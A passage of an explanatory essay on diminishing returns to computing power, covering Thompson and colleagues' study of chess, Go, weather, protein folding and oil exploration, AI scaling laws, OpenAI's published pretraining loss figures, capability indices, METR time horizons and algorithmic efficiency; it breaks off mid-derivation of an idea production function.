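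Hall and Jones's conclusion depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the value falls more slowly than in their baseline, so that well-being is close to the logarithm of consumption, the best share of income to spend on health falls over time. Studies of individual Americans also find that health spending rises less than in proportion to income, which contradicts the model. Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides the effect of income, since insured people do not pay the full price of care, and that the health share has risen in nearly every rich country despite very different health systems. But the American share has barely risen since 2010, although incomes have grown.

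Their model also describes a planner who spends every dollar well, and it leaves out insurance and hospital pricing. A rising health budget can be worthwhile even if, as the RAND experiment suggests, some of the care it pays for does little good.

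## Problems solved with more computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than the medical care a health budget buys. Engineers can give a machine's speed in operations per second in any decade, while health spending mixes useful care with waste and rising prices. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and results in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that steady gains in each field took exponential growth in computing power.

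### Gains from ten times the computing power

For each field, they fitted the formula for logarithmic returns:

performance = a + b·log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. A doubling gives about 30 percent of that gain.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
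| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 22 | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Temperature forecast, 7 days ahead | 18 | error 0.30°F smaller | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

Elo points rate players by their results against each other. The chess records run from 1957 to 2019 and use games against people until 2006, when programs had become too strong for human opponents. The Go records start in 1990, because few earlier programmers reported their hardware.

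The weather data come from NOAA, the American weather agency. Its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and its error in predicting daily high and low temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

Protein folding has the least data. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A contest called CASP scores predicted shapes from 0 to 100 against laboratory measurements. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest and could extract computing figures for only five systems. Two of the five are versions of AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, and the figure for the first version is a rough estimate.

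The oil analysis covers only BP's exploratory offshore wells. Three other companies were planned, but ExxonMobil and Total were dropped for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked implausible. The analysis also removes a time trend, because at a given level of computing power BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easy sites. BP's computing power grew so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that trend. The estimates imply that computing added about 10 points a year while depletion took away 14, and an error in one number would distort the other.

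The last column of the table measures only how closely the data points follow the fitted line. Thompson and colleagues treat it as the share of improvement that computing power explains. But if algorithms improved steadily over the same years, the points would follow the line just as closely, and the estimated effect of computing power would include the algorithms' contribution. For oil, the column covers only the variation left after the time trend.

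### Why the cost grows so fast

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player always had 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. With ten times the computing power, the program could therefore look one move further ahead. If each extra move adds about the same playing strength, strength rises with the logarithm of computing power, by about 73 Elo points per doubling on the estimate above. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, they expected a similar gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

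A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of each box produces eight times as many boxes. By NOAA's record, eight times the computing power cuts the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about 0.3°F. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank its boxes from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Reaching 1 kilometre with more detailed physics would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

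They do this because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow as the forecast runs on. Gros estimated how much this reduces the returns. He used the German weather service's scores for forecasts one to seven days ahead, which compare predicted and actual pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere. The error halved about every 10 years for one-day forecasts and about every 40 years for seven-day forecasts. Gros assumed that computing power doubled every 1.5 years, so accuracy grew as computing power raised to these exponents:

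one day ahead: 1.5 / 10 = 0.15

seven days ahead: 1.5 / 40 = 0.0375

At those rates, halving the error takes about 100 times the computing power for a one-day forecast and about 100 million times for a seven-day forecast. Gros calls this rapid fall in the exponent on harder tasks a "complexity barrier". The estimates probably overstate the effect of computing power, because they also include progress that came from satellites and better models.

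The errors in NOAA's temperature forecasts show a weaker version of the same pattern. A tenfold increase in computing power reduces the three-day and seven-day errors by almost the same number of degrees, which is about 8 percent of the three-day error and about 5 percent of the seven-day error.

### Returns to machines and returns to research

Thompson and colleagues relate the level of performance to the amount of a physical input, as an agronomist might relate a harvest to fertiliser, instead of calculating a research productivity ratio. They rejected an idea production function because it describes gains in performance per unit of input, which they did not measure. Their regression does not include the effort of the people who wrote the chess programs and weather models.

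The method used by Thompson and colleagues can show steeply diminishing returns even in a field where progress is cheap. Chess programs kept improving after 1997 while the machines that ran them became cheaper, because the price of computing power fell faster than programmers increased their use of it. In Go, costs jumped in 2008, when the developers of MoGo used a supercomputer, and again in 2016 with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These figures leave out the cost of the research that made computing cheaper, because most of it took place in the chip industry. Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing stops getting cheaper, each equal gain will need exponentially more money as well as exponentially more computing power.

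### Separating computing from algorithms

Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes the gains, citing experiments in the fields themselves. NOAA, for example, may let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves, and then use the result to justify a faster machine. Organisations also would not keep spending so much on computers that did not help. These are good reasons to believe that computing helps, but they do not measure how much. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson said that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to exploit 10 or 100 times more computing power. The study counts the benefit of those redesigns as part of the return to computing.

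Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the researchers also compared changes in performance with changes in computing power. In this comparison, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power falls from 242 to 93 Elo points for chess and from 43 to 22 percentage points for BP, but only from 246 to 209 for Go. For weather, the effect is statistically significant only for the three-day forecast. The test is harsh because programmers need time to make use of a new machine.

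Protein folding allows a better check because the developers of Rosetta, an older program, ran the same software with different amounts of computing power. Ten times the computing power raised its score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 points across the five different systems. (The paper's text gives Rosetta's gains as 3 to 8 percent, about ten times what the regression shows.) Most of the 6.7 points therefore came from new methods introduced alongside more computing power. But Rosetta's figure understates the value of computing power, since AlphaFold's method would have been impractical on much weaker machines.

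Games provide similar evidence. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hippke (2020), which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, examined about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as the leading conventional program and still beat it, because it did far more calculation on each position. Thompson and colleagues measure chess computing in positions per second, which does not account for this difference.

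### What the scales hide

The Elo scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten points for each point the opponent scores, so a 242-point lead means about four to one. If we measured playing strength by this ratio instead of by Elo points, ten times the computing power would multiply it by about four. Returns would then follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, and the diminishing returns in the same chess results would look much less sharp.

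Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the original scores and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These curves fit about as well as the logarithmic ones in most fields and better in Go. Over the range of the data, a power law with such a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm. The 2022 paper contrasts its result with the power laws of economic theory, while a later abstract, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023), presents the same finding as consistent with theory. A power law makes little sense for Elo scores, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing any prediction about who wins.

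Progress can also be measured in forecast length. In NOAA's record, each extra day ahead adds roughly 0.45°F to the error, so the third of a degree gained from ten times the computing power is equivalent to about 0.7 days of forecast. With NOAA's computing power growing about 50 percent a year, forecasts gain a little over one day per decade, close to meteorologists' usual rule of thumb. Most people would probably find the gain in days more useful to know than the gain in degrees, but both describe the same progress.

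### Learned methods in protein folding

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape using patterns learned from known structures, and its second version nearly solved the main task of the CASP contest in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median score for single proteins, counting only the best prediction for each, passed 90 that year. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. For most proteins, laboratory measurements are not precise enough to reveal further improvement.

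Thompson told MIT News that computing power predicted AlphaFold's gains well. This is weak support for the fitted line, since AlphaFold supplied two of the five data points used to fit it. The line also cannot continue. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a score of 92 would pass the maximum of 100 after two more such increases.

Predictions of how several proteins fit together have improved greatly but still fall short of laboratory accuracy. More computing can sometimes substitute for a better method. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that the newest AlphaFold was slightly better than its predecessor at predicting these complexes, but that the difference disappeared when the older version generated a very large number of candidate structures. For RNA, machine learning methods do no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main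 reason is that scientists have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting departed from the old trend more clearly. A learned weather model is trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the next six hours, then uses that prediction to produce the next one. ECMWF (2025) began running such a model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The learned model was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. If energy is a fair guide to computing power, NOAA's old trend implies that using a thousandth as much should have made the three-day forecast about 1°F worse.

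Part of the saving depends on earlier computing. The training records come from physics-based models that reconstruct past weather from observations, and ECMWF still uses a physics-based system to estimate each forecast's starting conditions. This may change, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts the weather directly from observations, which the centre is now bringing into real-time use.

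Learned weather models also have diminishing returns, similar to the scaling laws for language models. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs and found that the error followed a power law in the amount of data processed during training, counting repeats. For the design that gained most, Microsoft's Aurora, processing ten times as much data cut the squared error of a six-hour forecast by a factor of up to 3.2. The researchers recommend using extra computing power to train models for longer before making them larger.

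Extra computing power still improves longer weather forecasts less than shorter ones. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) ran learned models up to ten days ahead and found that the exponent linking training computing to error moved towards zero as the forecast lengthened. Gros had found the same for physics-based forecasts.

The supply of past weather data is also limited. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model trained in about six hours on 32 graphics processors. It beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast and matched GraphCast, a leading learned model from DeepMind, with roughly a seventeenth of GraphCast's training computation. Two further models, trained with 5 and 37.5 times as much computation as the first, were less accurate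 than the paper's scaling law predicted. The larger run had gone through the same 38 years of weather about 14 times, and the model had probably begun to memorise it. Stronger measures against memorising reduced the problem but did not bring the error down to the predicted level.

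## Computing power and the quality of AI models

Researchers found scaling laws in language models several years before they found them in learned weather forecasts. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Developers improve these models largely by training them with more computing power, counted in total calculations. This input is easy to measure, but the output is much harder, and returns can look very poor or very good depending on the measure an analyst picks.

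### Growth in computing power and spending

The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in the database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. About half of the models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

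The computing power used for OpenAI's flagship models has grown more slowly since 2023. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much as the model before, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). GPT-6 Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4 and used about 47 times as much, an increase of roughly threefold a year.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Unless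 computing has become more expensive, the two companies can keep growing at their current rates only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and recorded how well each one predicted text it had not seen. Their measure, the loss (also called log-perplexity), is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

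When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against computing power with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. That means a power law:

loss = k · C^(−0.05)

where C is computing power and k is a constant. To halve the loss, computing power has to grow by the factor that satisfies

(factor)^(−0.05) = 1/2

factor = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the computing power. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11 percent. If computing power grows 4.3-fold a year and nothing else changes, the loss halves in about nine and a half years. The other two inputs have similar curves: halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times the data, if the model is large enough to use it, or 8,000 times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), if there is enough data.

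The figure of a million depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach because text is partly unpredictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as Chinchilla after a model they trained, that includes a floor below which the loss can't fall. The loss above that floor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes only about 90 times the computing power. The same formula also supports Ord's view that the 2022 results are more discouraging than the 2020 ones, because the total loss flattens out as it nears the floor and so falls more slowly than a pure power law.

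Loss is a logarithm, like the Elo scale in chess. A fall from 6 to 3, the range in one of the 2020 charts, means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. Measured by that probability, a million times the computing power made the model 20 times better, although it only halved the loss.

### Poor returns or a good purchase

Ord considers the returns very poor. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and by that measure the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In computer science, a problem whose computing requirements rise that steeply is usually considered intractable. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, but argues that they reduce the requirement by the same factor at every level of accuracy, without changing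 how steeply it rises. He sums up the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts much the same curve but draws the opposite conclusion. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains are predictable over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate the gains before spending the money. Altman also claimed that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

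The third claim matters most to the argument. Suppose that intelligence I is the base-ten logarithm of computing power C, and that each extra unit of I multiplies economic value V by 10^m. Then

V = 10^(m·I) = C^m

If m is 1, value grows in proportion to spending on computing power. If m is above 1, value grows faster than spending, even though intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Ord also allows that financial returns may scale much better than technical ones, and that scaling could be worth the cost for a company that reaches a very valuable system before its money runs out.

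Revenue so far fits an m of about 1. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Revenue grew at least as fast as their spending on computing. But some of the growth comes from new customers finding uses for abilities that models already had. You and Bye point out that this source of growth usually fades after a few years, while growth from better models can last as long as the models improve.

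In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the essayist Gwern Branwen notes that returns to scaling have always diminished, so the more useful test is whether models do worse than the known power laws predict. The 2020 curve predicts that loss falls 11 percent with ten times the computing power, so a lab whose loss fell only 3 percent would be doing worse than predicted. To run this test, an outsider needs both the loss and the computing power of each model, and developers rarely publish either.

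### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Learning to predict text is the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and is adjusted to favor whatever led to good answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Since 2024 developers have used it to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This added two more inputs, the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses each time it answers a question.

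When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. One plots accuracy against the computing power used to train the model, and the other against the computing power used to answer the questions. Accuracy rises in roughly a straight line on both charts, and the axis for computing power is logarithmic. As Ord points out, these are logarithmic returns.

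The early steps on the reinforcement learning curve took little computing power, however. If pretraining takes 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning takes 1, raising the second figure to 10 and then to 100 moves the model up two steps on the curve but only doubles the total, from 101 to 200. The next step takes 1,000 units and raises the total to 1,100. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued on these grounds that the rapid progress of 2025 was plausibly a one-time gain, as reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, and that it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

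Longer reasoning has a different cost problem, because the developer pays for it with every answer. But Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips rose 2.6-fold.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. It measured each model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, using the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss to set shared safety limits.

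The table lists the levels that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes from the announcement. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
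| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The fall was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that also appears in OpenAI's chart. The multiple is uncertain because the second line rests on less than a year of releases. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

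Loss was nearly flat before the break in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but almost all of that improvement came from later training stages. The exception to the flat trend is GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss well before the break, but it went back to models with a higher one.

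### What caused the break

Ord suspects that the shape of the chart comes from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and it consists of code. If recent models trained on more code, their loss on code would fall even if they had learned little else. OpenAI has also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and this changes the average loss per token. The known change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the flat part of the chart but can't explain a break in 2026.

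Some evidence counts against the objection about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three measures agreed closely. OpenAI may have shifted its training data further towards code than the developers of these models did, but a general artefact of this kind should have made the three measures differ.

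A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, fell behind on pretraining, and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The break coincides with a model known internally as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a stock of unused ideas and far more computing power than its last big training run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

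The 2020 scaling law gives this some support. GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times as much computing power as GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, that should cut the loss by about 18 percent, from 0.91 to 0.75. OpenAI's models reached about 0.76 in 2026. The near match is partly luck, since the exponent comes from older models and different text. But it suggests that OpenAI's models ended up about as good as steady scaling since 2023 would have made them.

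This calculation doesn't account for better algorithms, though. If they had cut the computing power needed threefold a year, the effect over the same period would have equaled a further 47-fold increase in computing power, and the loss should have fallen to about 0.62. By Branwen's test, OpenAI is close to the old curve if only computing power is counted, but well behind it if algorithmic progress is also counted. Either the exponent is smaller on OpenAI's code, perhaps because the loss is approaching a floor, or pretraining algorithms improved more slowly than Epoch AI estimated.

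Pachocki expects algorithms to matter more from now on, and wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Their effects will be difficult to separate from those of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements barely help small models but greatly help large ones. In a hypothetical example, the same design change saves 10 percent of the computing power in a small training run and 75 percent in a run 100,000 times larger. If OpenAI had collected such ideas while its models stayed small, scaling up would have produced their benefits all at once.

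The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If a backlog caused the faster decline in 2026, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare computing power. The loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the 2026 rate, and more than three years at the earlier rate.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, in a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but the levels can't.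 The shapes fit the account of a delay at OpenAI, since Anthropic had no long flat stretch and has less of a break. But Anthropic's curve steepened too, so some of the acceleration may be real.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it is a poor basis for limiting AI development because it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a cap on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' abilities but barely changed their loss.

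Gaming the measure could be very simple. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They still favour a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement. Developers had no reason to inflate their models' loss in the years the chart covers, so gaming is a problem for future limits but hardly affects the historical record.

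### Benchmark scores and capability indices

Most people judge AI models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark score can't go above 100 percent, so progress on it has to slow down eventually, even if the models keep improving at a steady rate. Exam statisticians handle this by estimating a hidden ability. In the version Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

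1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability starts two units below the difficulty and gains one unit a year scores 12 percent, then 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95. Judged by the score, progress speeds up and then nearly stops, though ability rose by the same amount every year.

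The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks in a similar way. Like Elo, it is a logarithmic scale based on odds, and it has no ceiling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch's recent trend line for the leading models rises 16.6 points a year.

AI capabilities began improving faster well before loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best fit was two separate lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. The fourth, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures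 that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

The speed-up may have happened at different times in different companies. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break occurred at OpenAI, whose ECI slope roughly doubled, and that Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic since that month on AECI, a variant of the index. METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of it, but had no decisive evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, each company got one boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's came later. A single speed-up at each company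 fits that explanation better than it fits a steady acceleration driven by AI help.

### Why the indices show no break in 2026

The ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, show no change of trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Loss probably tracks some part of intelligence, so a sevenfold acceleration should show in both indices. On December 5, 2026, according to Techkoll's summary, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more reasoning before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between that skill and the one loss measures has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write as much as they need.

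So the gains of 2024 and 2025 could have come mostly from better use of tokens, and those of 2026 more from better prediction, while the total kept rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation requires a coincidence, since one source of progress has to slow at about the time the other speeds up. A test that forbids written reasoning would help settle the matter, because the 2026 break should show up clearly in its results.

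To separate the gains from better pretraining from other gains, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

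### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon. METR times people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released from 2024 on, the doubling time is closer to 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

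A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easier range quickly, which made part of the recorded growth look more impressive than it was. At longer durations, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed.

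The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, including those for tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter and could change the doubling time too.

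Work inside companies must meet a stricter standard than these tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic checks. In August 2025 METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that February, passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 tasks taken from real open-source projects, but none of its code was ready to use without changes. A horizon that counted only usable work would have been far shorter. If the gap between passing tests and producing usable work stayed constant, the horizon would be shorter but its doubling time would be the same. Newer models write much better code, so the gap has probably narrowed, and if it has, horizons on real work have grown faster than METR's chart shows. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

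### The return to ten times the computing power

Computing power that grows 4.3-fold a year grows tenfold in about 19 months. The table uses this rate to convert each yearly trend into a gain per tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grew more slowly in the years covered, all of the gains are larger than the table shows.

| Measure of output | Change per year | Change per tenfold increase in computing power |
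|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity, 2022 to early 2026 | −0.022 | −0.035 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity, since February 2026 | −0.156 | −0.25 |
| ECI score of the leading models | +16.6 points | +26 points |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.5 months | about 10-fold | about 40-fold |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | over 4-fold | about 9-fold |

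The ECI row shows linear returns on exponential investment. Revenue follows a power law with an exponent close to 1, so it shows almost no diminishing returns. The time horizon has an exponent of about 0.8 at the older pace. At the newer pace the exponent is about 1.6, which would mean increasing returns.

None of these is the return to computing power alone, because over the same years researchers improved the algorithms, and the price of a given level of performance fell faster than for any earlier transformative technology, as Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the 2020 experiments, which held the method fixed, ten times the computing power cut the loss by 11 percent. Before 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 4 percent for each supposed tenfold increase, probably because the company's pretraining runs were growing much more slowly than 4.3-fold a year.

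## Research effort and algorithmic progress in AI

AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better ways to train them. Analysts measure the effect of better training methods separately by estimating how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Returns diminish if each further cut in that amount takes more research than the last.

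### Algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the computing power needed doubles efficiency. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

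Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. It equals the computing power actually used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows threefold a year and computing power 4.3-fold, effective compute grows about 13-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute for pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold when improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching models to use tools, are included.

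Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so analysts usually infer it as the part of the improvement that extra computing power does not explain, much as economists infer total factor productivity. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect therefore vary widely. The most common figure, from a 2024 study of pretraining, is threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for models as large as the leading ones. A 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training is tenfold a year.

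GPT-2 is small by today's standards, but a gain of 1.5-fold a year would compound to only 17-fold over seven years, not 700-fold. Programmers compete in public to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, so that level has had far more tuning than most, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Fitting the idea production function

To estimate r, an analyst needs a series for algorithmic efficiency (A), a series for research effort (S), and a way to fit the idea production function to both. Erdil and colleagues compare the shortcut of dividing the two growth rates with three more demanding methods. The first is linear regression. Taking logarithms of both sides of the function gives

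ln(growth rate of A) = ln(α) − β·ln(A) + λ·ln(S)

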